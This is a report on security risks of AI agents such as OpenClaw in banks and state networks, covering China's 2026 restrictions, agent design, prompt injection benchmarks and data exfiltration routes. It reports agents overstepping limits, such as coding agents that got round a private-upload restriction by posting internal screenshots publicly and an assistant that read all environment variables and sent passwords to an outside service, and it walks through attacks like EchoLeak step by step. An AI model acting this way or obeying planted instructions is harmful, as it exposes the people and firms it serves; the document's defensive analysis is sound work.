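# Security Risks of AI Agents with Access to Private Data in Banks and Military Networks

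## What a personal AI agent can reach, and why China restricted one in 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions on a computer to reach a goal set by its user. People install it on their own machines to clear inboxes, book restaurants and check in for flights. On 11 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the country's largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing it on office devices for security reasons. An agent that can clear an inbox can also read everything in it, and on a bank's computer it may be able to read customer records.

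The notices varied in strictness, according to the Bloomberg article that Singapore's The Straits Times ran as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. Some barred certain employees, including some at state-run banks, from installing the software on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. Others required only approval before use, so the Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* oversimplifies them. Several recipients had to tell their superiors if they had already installed OpenClaw, so that someone could check the machine and possibly remove the software.

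All of this comes from people Bloomberg did not name because they were discussing a private announcement. The industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. In a separate report the same day, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who also said that agencies and state enterprises had warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The warning is therefore reasonably well supported. There is much less support for the claim that the ban also covered the families of military personnel, which came from a single person who spoke to Bloomberg. The Hacker News (2026) repeated that claim without adding a second source.

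While Chinese regulators were warning about OpenClaw, local governments were subsidising the technology. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) lists subsidies of up to 4 million yuan (about $580,000) for demonstration projects in one district of Shenzhen and up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers in a high-tech zone in Hefei. Tencent and other large Chinese firms offered one-click installation. Several banking professionals told Liao and Chen that internal bank networks strictly restrict tools of this kind, which suggests that the notices changed little for some bank staff. By contrast, some quantitative trading teams at brokerages were trying OpenClaw for organising data and writing reports.

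### How an agent works

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can write a reply to an email but cannot send it. The software around the model provides tools, which are functions such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command. The software runs these functions when the model's output calls them. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, similarly distinguishes conventional AI tools, which respond to a single prompt, from agents, which make plans and act on the user's behalf through browsers, code and other services.

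Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published OpenClaw in November 2025 as a hobby project. He called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and settled on the present name at the end of January 2026. By May it had more than 330,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software's design and weaknesses.

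The core of the program is a loop, which its developers set out in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. Suppose a bank employee writes to the agent on WhatsApp and asks it to find a customer's last letter and draft an answer. Somewhat simplified, the following happens:

1. The message arrives at the gateway, the part of the software that connects to chat apps and works out which conversation a message belongs to.
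2. The software assembles the context, which is all the text that the model will see: standing instructions, descriptions of the available skills, saved notes, the conversation so far and the new request.
3. The software passes the context to the model. The model returns either an answer for the employee or a request to use a tool, here a search of the documents folder.
4. The software checks that the request has the right form, runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
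5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model produces a final answer. The software posts it in the chat and saves a record of the session.

Checking the form of a request catches malformed requests but can miss well-formed ones that are unwise. In step 4, the customer's letter and the employee's instructions are combined into one text, where an outsider's words can start to act as commands. The next section explains how this happens.

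The employee never sees most of this, only an ordinary chat. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner gave it. On a private phone, that may be one person. But once a user connects OpenClaw to a shared Slack channel, the agent may accept instructions from anyone in the channel, according to the *Case Study* (2026) by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator.

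Models keep nothing from one session to the next unless the software gives it to them again. OpenClaw does this with persistent memory stored in plain text files. Its documentation describes one file for the user's preferences, one for lasting facts and decisions, and dated daily notes; the software loads the first two when a session starts. The files are easy to inspect and correct, but a harmful sentence that gets into one can reach the model again in later sessions. IMDA warns that such an entry survives a restart.

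Skills are add-ons that guide the agent through a particular job, such as querying a database. Each is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code. Users can write their own or download them from ClawHub, a public marketplace where anyone can submit one.

### What OpenClaw can reach by default

OpenClaw has the same privileges as the user account that installs it. IMDA explains that the agent can therefore open every file that the account can, unless the user turns on sandboxing, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the machine. These files include OpenClaw's stored credentials, the keys and tokens that let it into the user's mail, calendar and other services. An attacker who gains control of the agent gains access to all of these files and services.

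According to OpenClaw's description of its runtime, the agent's tools for reading, writing and editing files and for running commands are always available unless the user sets a policy against them. These commands are instructions to the operating system, so they can install programs or delete folders. In the September 2026 version of the trust model, the standard setting for a single trusted user still lets the agent run commands on the host computer without asking for approval.

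The developers defend that setting as a deliberate choice for the user's convenience. The argument has some merit for the users they have in mind, since an agent saves little work if its user must approve every command. The developers designed it for one owner, or a small team whose members trust each other completely, and they tell anyone whose users don't trust each other to run separate installations. They also assume that an outsider can manipulate the model, and they advise users to limit in advance what a manipulated agent could damage.

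The first assumption fits banks poorly. Banks deliberately divide access among staff, so that a branch employee cannot see the trading book and a trader cannot alter a customer's address. An agent on an employee's computer stays within those divisions because it can open only what the employee can open. But it can use all of that employee's access, and it takes in text from outside and acts on it at machine speed. If that text asks for the entire customer list, the agent may comply where an employee would probably question the request.

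Data can also leave during ordinary use, without an attacker. OpenClaw typically relies on a model run by an outside company, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and IMDA notes that the software may send messages, files and emails to that company as context without the user's knowledge. A Chinese state bank's customer records could therefore end up on American servers. Using a Chinese model would avoid that problem, and OpenClaw supports several. Bloomberg's article connects the notices with Xi Jinping's view of data as a matter of national security, but does not give foreign models as a reason for them.

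### The alert of 10 March

The notices were private. The closest thing to a public explanation for them is an alert that China's computer emergency response team, CNCERT, issued on the evening of 10 March, a day before the press reports. The alert's timing and subject are consistent with it having led to the notices, but no available document shows that it did.

CNCERT's alert began with the privileges described above. According to China Daily, CNCERT judged that the default security settings were "extremely fragile", so an attacker who found any way in could easily take full control of the system. CNCERT then named four risks, which CGTN (2026), the English-language arm of Chinese state television, describes in the most detail.

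The first risk was prompt injection, in which an agent reads text written by an outsider and treats it as an instruction. CNCERT's example was a web page with hidden text that causes OpenClaw to disclose system keys. OpenClaw's developers do not dispute that this can happen, but their trust model does not class prompt injection as a vulnerability in the software unless the attack also gets past another control, such as the sandbox. They close reports that do not meet this condition without action. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, but it leaves whoever installed the agent to deal with the problem.

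OpenClaw can also cause harm without an attacker. It may misunderstand what its user wants and delete emails or what CNCERT, in CGTN's translation, calls "core production information". Bloomberg describes a milder case, in which a user reported that OpenClaw sent hundreds of unwanted messages after it gained access to iMessage.

CNCERT also warned of malicious add-ons, called skills, which can steal keys, install a backdoor, or add the computer to a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that an attacker controls. IMDA cites scans of ClawHub by the security firm Koi Security, which had already found 341 malicious skills on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers but delivered a program that steals data from Apple computers. Badly written skills are also a risk. Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public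 agent skills contained at least one vulnerability.

The last and most conventional risk was known flaws in OpenClaw's own code. *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WASOC), described one that let a malicious website hijack the agent without any action by the user. It had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and affected every version before 2026.1.29. WASOC had received no reports of attackers exploiting it on the state government's networks. By late April, according to IMDA, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, with over 100 rated high severity and over 10 rated critical. The total is high partly because researchers look hardest at widely installed software, and the developers have since fixed many of the flaws. Even so, a dozen or so flaws that let a stranger take over the machine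 is a lot for a program with this much access.

CNCERT warned that in finance and energy, the agent could leak core business data, trade secrets and code, or even paralyze entire business systems. It said that improper installation and use had already created serious risks, but the press accounts of the alert don't identify any bank or agency that had suffered a loss. The alert is best read as a description of what the agent's design makes possible. CNCERT advised users to isolate the agent, keep it off the open internet, avoid storing keys in plain text, and install skills only from sources they trust, and it issued fuller guidelines later that month. It did not tell people to stop using the agent, so employers that banned it went further than CNCERT had asked.

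### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists commonly classify harm to information by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see the data. Integrity means the data are correct and nobody has altered them without authority. Availability means people can use the data and systems when they need them. An agent that can read, send and change files can affect these properties.

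| Property | Power that threatens it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Reading private files, together with sending | Hidden text on a web page induces the agent to give away system keys (CNCERT) |
| Integrity | Changing files; also sending messages in the user's name | A malicious skill installs a backdoor on the computer (CNCERT) |
| Availability | Changing files, in particular deleting them | The agent misreads a request and deletes production data (CNCERT) |

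Reading and sending share a row because neither alone is enough to leak data to an outsider. An agent can properly read a customer's file and tell only the employee who asked for it, but harm begins when the contents go to someone who has no right to them. Changing files is different because a single wrong command can do damage immediately.

### The lethal trifecta

Bloomberg's article cites a researcher who called OpenClaw's combination of powers a "lethal trifecta". The phrase comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), published in June 2025, five months before Steinberger released OpenClaw. It refers to three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily get an agent with all three to fetch private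 data and send it to the attacker.

The bank employee's request from earlier shows why this kind of theft requires an agent that can read outside letters, open customer accounts and send information out of the bank. Suppose the customer's letter contains a line, written by a thief, telling the agent to collect other customers' account details and email them to a certain address. An agent without access to those accounts may obey but have nothing to send. If it can open the accounts but can't send anything out, it may gather the details in a file that never leaves the bank. If it never reads outside letters, the thief's line doesn't reach it. An agent with all three abilities can carry out the theft using files and an email account it already has permission to use, so the thief needs no stolen password or flaw in the bank's software.

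Models respond differently from one run to the next, so Willison says only that there is "a very good chance" that a model will follow a planted instruction. If the first attempt fails, the attacker can try again with another message.

Each of the three capabilities is ordinary, and one tool can provide them all. An email account holds private data, receives text from anyone, and can send messages. Willison gives the example of a GitHub connector that let an agent read private code, read public comments that an attacker could write, and publish changes where the attacker would see them. It is especially hard to list every way an agent could send data out. A request to a website, the loading of an image, or a link that the user clicks can all carry data to an outsider.

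Before OpenClaw existed, Willison had collected dozens of such attacks against products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This is harder with software like OpenClaw because no vendor controls all the parts. Users choose their own mail accounts, chat apps and skills, and no developer knows which combination they have built. Willison advises them never to give one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. This severely restricts a personal assistant, because much of what people want from one is reading and answering private mail, including messages from strangers.

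The trifecta describes how an agent can be used to steal data, so it only partly covers two of CNCERT's worries. An agent can delete production data by mistake, even with no attacker and no way to send data out. A planted instruction can also make an agent delete files if the agent reads untrusted content and is able to change files, so a bank that blocked every outgoing message would still be exposed. Keeping the agent off office computers protects the files on those machines in both cases. The rule on personal phones probably follows the same reasoning, since a phone on the company's network may reach internal systems that it couldn't reach from home.

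## How text from outside becomes an instruction to the agent

The thief's line in the customer's letter is an indirect prompt injection, so called because the attacker never talks to the agent and only leaves text where the agent will read it. The theft works if the model treats a sentence from the letter as though the employee had written it. This mistake is not easy to prevent. The bank's software has a record of which words came from the employee and which came from the letter, but it can pass that record to the model only by writing it into the text.

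### One sequence of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) describes this formally. At every step, an agent has a context C with four parts: the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and actions, and outside content such as emails, files and web pages. A function Γ turns C into one sequence of tokens, and the model Π picks the next action from that sequence, so the action is Π(Γ(C)). Any difference between the four parts reaches the model only if Γ includes it in the sequence.

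The software labels each piece of text by its source. OpenClaw gives the owner's message the role "user" and a letter fetched by a tool the role "toolResult". But the model receives these labels as tokens, like the rest of the text. Developers train their models to give the user's words priority over text that a tool returned, and this works most of the time. But this priority is a strong habit learned from examples, and it may fail on a letter unlike any of them. A language model has no separate step that checks the label and refuses to act on anything marked as a tool result, as an ordinary program could.

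Developers can't simply train models to ignore every instruction in outside text, because a lot of office work consists of following such instructions. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, the user asks the agent to open a to-do list and complete the items in order, but an attacker has added an item to the list. The user did tell the agent to do what the file says. To spot the added item, the agent has to judge what the user would want, and a label on the file isn't enough for that.

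### One letter, from the inbox to the tool call

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) divides an agent's work into stages and examines what can go wrong at each. The customer's letter passes through most of these stages.

An attacker's instruction can arrive in an ordinary email. A malware scanner finds nothing because the email contains only text. The instruction may be invisible to a person, in white type on a white page or in the file's metadata, but software that extracts the text can still pick it up. The instruction has no effect until the employee who received the email asks the agent to draft a reply.

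The agent's search tool then returns the letter, and the software adds it to the context. The thief's sentence is now in the same sequence of tokens as the employee's request. It stays there for the rest of the task, and longer if the agent copies it into its saved notes.

Next the model produces a plan or a next step. Usually this is a draft reply, but sometimes it is a request to look up other customers' accounts, as if that were part of answering the letter. The software accepts the request because it has the right form, and the database allows it because the employee's account has permission to see those records. The agent then asks to send an email. The employee might have wanted either action on another day.

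At the end, the employee sees a polite draft reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that people tend to read only an agent's final answer. A log of the tool calls usually exists, but it is too long and complicated for most people to check.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, an operating system designer, named this kind of failure in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. His example came from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler at the company had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

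The compiler used the authority the company had given it to carry out the user's request, without anyone breaking in. Similarly, an agent that reads the thief's letter uses the employee's authority to carry out the thief's instructions.

The usual defences therefore do little against an instruction that a thief puts in a letter to the bank. A password confirms who is logging in, but the agent logs in correctly, as the employee's agent. A firewall controls which connections are allowed, but a bank has to allow outgoing mail to answer its customers. Encryption stops strangers from reading or altering the letter on its way, so the thief's instruction arrives intact. Access permissions help by limiting how much can be stolen, but they don't prevent the theft.

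Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to the request. A user who names a file would also hand over a token granting the right to write to it, and the compiler would use that token instead of its own general permission. This is harder to do with an agent because the model produces one plan from everything in its context, and the resulting tool call has no record of whose text prompted it.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

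Web programmers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection, since the late 1990s. A website would build a database command in the language SQL by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor had typed into a box. A visitor who typed SQL into the box could change the command, and the database would run it.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the text, which the database can use only as a value. If the visitor types a valid SQL command into the name box, the database looks for a customer with that name, however the command is worded. SQL injection still happens because programmers sometimes forget to use parameterised queries.

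The fix works because a database can compare a name with its records without understanding the name. An agent has to understand a letter to answer it, and the model that interprets the letter also chooses the agent's next action. English also has no grammar that separates commands from content. "Please send the statement to my accountant" can be a legitimate request or an attempted theft, depending on who wrote it.

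Developers can put firm limits around the model, such as restricting which tools it may call after it has read outside text. The model itself so far has no equivalent of the parameterised query. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The practical question is therefore how often it succeeds.

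### LivePI: attacks on a working copy of OpenClaw

Zhao and colleagues set up OpenClaw on a rented server with test accounts for email and chat, invented personal files and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a little real money. They tried 169 attacks on it with each of five models. The attacks had five aims, including emailing out a summary of the inbox, switching off the firewall and sending money from the wallet. An attack counted as successful only if the outside text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the aim.

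The attacker in this test could place text in one channel and got one try per case. For the email, document and web tutorial cases, the researchers used ten ways of presenting the malicious request, chosen from 77 in pilot runs. They used the same ten against every model, so the attacker could not adjust the text after a failure. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's aim.

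| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Web tutorial (50) | Code packages (4) | All 169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 0% | 100% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 0% | 100% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 20% | 100% | 29.6% |

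The totals in the last column depend heavily on the mix of channels. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed 18 times, and 15 of those failures were in group chats. Two more came from code packages, where the agent downloaded and ran a harmful program, so the attack didn't need text that misled the model. The remaining failure was the only one in the 150 cases with text planted in an email, a document or a tutorial. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 31 of the same 150 cases.

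Zhao and colleagues traced OpenClaw's code and found that the group-chat attack worked because OpenClaw gave every group member's message the role "user", the same as the owner's. The model had no label to tell a stranger from its owner, so a better model wouldn't help. The attack worked even from an account that the owner had never paired with the agent. It is debatable whether this counts as prompt injection, since the attacker addressed the agent openly, but an office that connects the agent to a team channel is exposed either way.

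### A public competition

Unlike LivePI's attackers, the 464 participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe could learn from their failures. They competed for $40,000 in prizes. The organisers, led by the security firm Gray Swan, wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent uses office tools, works on code or operates a computer screen. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them released in 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. In 32 of the scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

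Participants knew much more than an outsider attacking a bank's agent would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text entered it, knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, and saw its response before trying again. But the organisers hid the models' names and the full definitions of the agent's tools. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

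Only half a percent of the roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants still found a working attack in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in every scenario. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the participants had not run out of ideas when the competition closed.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on how often a single planted message succeeds, because real attackers know less than the participants did. This is reasonable for human attackers of similar skill, but software can now also produce strong attacks.

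### What the developers report

AI developers publish a system card, a document on tests and risks, with each major model. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, uses a benchmark that Anthropic built with Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark has 28 scenarios across coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks that work on a wide range of targets. Because the attacks are ready-made, the benchmark measures resistance to known methods more than to an attacker who studies this particular model.

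Prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and for 2.0% of attackers allowed 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All these figures come from Anthropic's card, and independent figures for the rival models would be useful. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent.

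Google's models do similarly well against old attacks. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) say that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competitions succeed against recent Gemini models. But their further tests found that prompt injection was still a problem.

Researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a user's task while an attacker tries to make it call one unrelated tool, for example to record a blood pressure reading while the agent is booking a tutor. The attacker, a group of AI agents, could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. It saw the target's responses and how close each attempt came to succeeding, but not the target's private reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, resisted every attempt in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so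 in 10, and the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in one each.

In other tests from the same month, attacks on those three open models succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection ran 949 attacks per model in a test based on AgentDojo, an older benchmark that includes banking tasks, and 560 per model in a test based on a newer benchmark. All of the attacks used one fixed message template.

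The two tests differ in more than the attacker. Reflection's attack often sought something plainly harmful, such as forwarding a security code, while DeepMind chose harmless actions so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising harm. DeepMind also switched off the protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models. Even so, the drop from nearly perfect defence to almost none is too large to ignore. A score near zero against a fixed message is very weak evidence of how a model will hold up against an attacker who can keep changing the message, and Reflection's report acknowledges this limit.

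### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models generally resist injected instructions better than older ones. With 15 attempts, 5.5% of attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Subtler attacks show the same trend. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests injections that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it, and these succeeded 20.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.1% against Sonnet 4.5.

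Newer models don't always improve much, though. GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.5, at 20.0% against 20.8%. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation, possibly due to chance, between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to injection. The way a developer trains its models seems to affect their resistance more than their general ability does.

Attackers also get the newer models. In DeepMind's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 73 of 100 scenarios when the attacker also used Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in 34 when the attacker used Gemini 4 Argon. If a bank approves an agent and leaves it on the same model, the agent will therefore face stronger attacks a year later with the same resistance.

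Whether an attack succeeds depends at least as much on the setting as on the model's age. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Outside a test, an attacker can usually send another email. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

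1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each malicious email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Several of the published tests give rates for both single and repeated attempts, so we can check the formula. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from the cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.

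| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

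The formula overestimates the risk every time, and by a wide margin when there are many attempts, probably mainly because scenarios differ. Suppose, as an extreme case, that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other 99. A single attempt on a randomly chosen scenario has a 1% chance of success, and making a hundred attempts on that scenario doesn't raise it. Real tests fall somewhere between this case and one in which all attempts are independent. A bank may be safer than the formula suggests if its agent's job is hard to attack, but a bank with a weak spot may lose data on the first attempt.

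An attacker that learns from its attempts, however, becomes more likely to succeed as it continues. In DeepMind's test, the attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. A constant success rate would have produced about 26 by then. The gap is modest for a sample this size, but it is consistent with an attacker that improves over time. Repeated attempts also helped Gray Swan's automated attacker when it tested Reflection's Beam model in everyday agent tasks, some of them run in OpenClaw. Single attempts rarely worked, but with up to 200 attempts per task, the attacker succeeded in most of the tasks.

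Employees may also get no warning of a failed attack, because an agent that ignores an injected instruction generally seems to carry on with its work. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 21,532 undefended runs, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, while no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0%.

These rates apply only to messages that contain an attack, which most mail doesn't, so they aren't the chance that a given email will compromise a bank. A thief outside the bank also rarely sees how the agent responded. But attempts against different banks aren't independent. In the competition, one family of nearly identical messages worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If many banks run agents on the same model, a thief can look for a working message on a private copy of the agent, with no bank watching, and then send it to all of them.

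## How private data leaves through an agent

A thief who plants an instruction gains nothing until the data reaches them. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. With an agent, it often happens through features that the owner wanted, but some of the larger leaks of 2026 involved no thief.

### Messages and emails

In the bank example, the agent emails the customers' details to the thief, using the employee's permission to read them and to send mail outside the bank.

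The bank's mail log would show a message sent from the employee's real account, through the bank's own server, to an outside address, like many that staff send every day. Software that scans outgoing mail for account numbers might catch a plain list, but it could miss one that the agent had reworded or encoded. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) makes the more general point that an attack through the agent's channels looks like normal operation in the logs.

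MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, rates exfiltration through an agent's tools as "realized", which means that attackers have used it, not just researchers. Researchers carried out all four of the OpenClaw attacks that MITRE investigated, so the rating seems to rest on other attacks.

### Web addresses and link previews

Everything after the question mark in a web address goes to the website's server, which usually records it. Shops use that space for search terms, for example. An attacker who runs a website can get an agent to write a link to that site with a customer's account number after the question mark. When someone opens the link, the number goes to the attacker's server. The agent only has to be able to read the data and answer its user, so this works even if it doesn't have permission to send email.

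Some chat apps automatically fetch the page behind a link to preview its title and a picture, so data can leak without a click. In *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, the security firm PromptArmor tested these previews with links written by agents. It found that data can leave as soon as the agent's reply appears, and that OpenClaw's default settings for Telegram allowed this. One line in OpenClaw's configuration file turns the previews off, but the user can still leak the data by clicking the link.

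The danger of link previews was known well before OpenClaw existed. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) passed on security researcher Johann Rehberger's warning about Slack and Discord, along with the setting that stops Slack from previewing an app's links. More than a year later, OpenClaw's developers still left previews on for Telegram.

A company's own monitoring may show very little of this. The chat company's preview bot sends the request to the thief's site, so the office network probably carries only the usual encrypted traffic to Telegram. *ShadowLeak*, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, could be similarly hard to detect. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the request might never appear in the user's browser or the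 employer's records, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers behind ShadowLeak reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

Even looking up a website's name can carry data out. Before a computer connects to a site, it looks up the site's address in DNS, the internet's directory, and the lookup is passed to a server that the site's owner can control. An account number placed in the name reaches the owner even if a firewall then blocks the connection. In *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, Poireault (2026) describes SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that combined prompt injection with this method. They exposed customer records held in Salesforce without requiring the victim to click on anything.

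### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack through a web address is EchoLeak, which worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so they had to get the data out through an answer on the employee's screen. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past Microsoft's defences:

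1. The attacker sends an employee an email that asks for confidential project files. It reads like a request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about the project. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows its instructions and puts sensitive details into a web address in the answer. Microsoft's software removed ordinary links from such answers but missed a less common way of writing them.
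3. The address is that of an image, so the employee's program tries to load it immediately.
4. Microsoft allowed the program to load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it fetched the attacker's.

The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image. A network monitor would have recorded a request to Microsoft, which is routine in a company that uses Microsoft's software all day.

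Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public heard of it, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Thousands of companies were using the product, but nobody is known to have lost data.

Microsoft had fixed a similar flaw in July 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the attack, from February of that year, which hid inbox data in a link that the employee had to click. Six months after the fix, Aim Security had a version that needed no click. In a 2026 advertisement in the newsletter tl;dr sec, the security firm Varonis described a one-click theft of data from Gmail, Calendar and Drive through Microsoft Copilot, the third Copilot flaw it had found that year.

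### Files shared too widely

An agent can also leak a file by putting it where outsiders can read it. This requires permission to upload files or to change who can open them.

Coding agents leaked private data on a large scale in 2026 without any attacker. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that the security firm Glow found more than 13,000 internal screenshots from 343 firms on public GitHub pages. Some showed customer records or financial data, and the exposed files also included screen recordings of an interface for moving money.

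Developers like to attach before-and-after pictures to a proposed change in a program. A person can do this on GitHub's website, but agents work through a command-line tool that couldn't attach images to private projects. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, the agents got around this by storing the pictures in a public project and linking to them. In one case, the agents saved this workaround as a skill, and many of them then used it for every task.

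To a monitor, this looks like a developer's routine upload to GitHub. In 93% of cases the pictures were under the developer's own username, so a firm that checked only its company account would have missed them. A defence against prompt injection wouldn't have helped either, because nobody had injected a prompt.

In a similar accident, OpenAI's research agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, according to The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026).

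### Text sent to the model's provider

An agent that uses an outside company's model sends its context to that company at every step, so this kind of leak requires no permission beyond a connection to the company.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a leak during ordinary programming work. A coding assistant could not find a settings file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords. Everything it read became part of its context, and it sent live passwords to an outside AI service this way over ten sessions. The story is an anecdote from a security vendor that does not name the company, but it is not surprising.

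How much harm this does depends on what happens to the text after it is received. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security firm Dragos, tested this between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how his team sent about two million requests containing fake secrets, such as web links and keys to Amazon's cloud service. Each secret went into only one request, to one provider, so any later use of it showed where the leak was.

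Intruders had access to at least three hosting companies. They stole a couple of hundred of the fake keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The fake keys had travelled alongside real customers' requests, which the intruders almost certainly copied too. Moore also found resellers that could read and keep their customers' prompts without breaking into anything.

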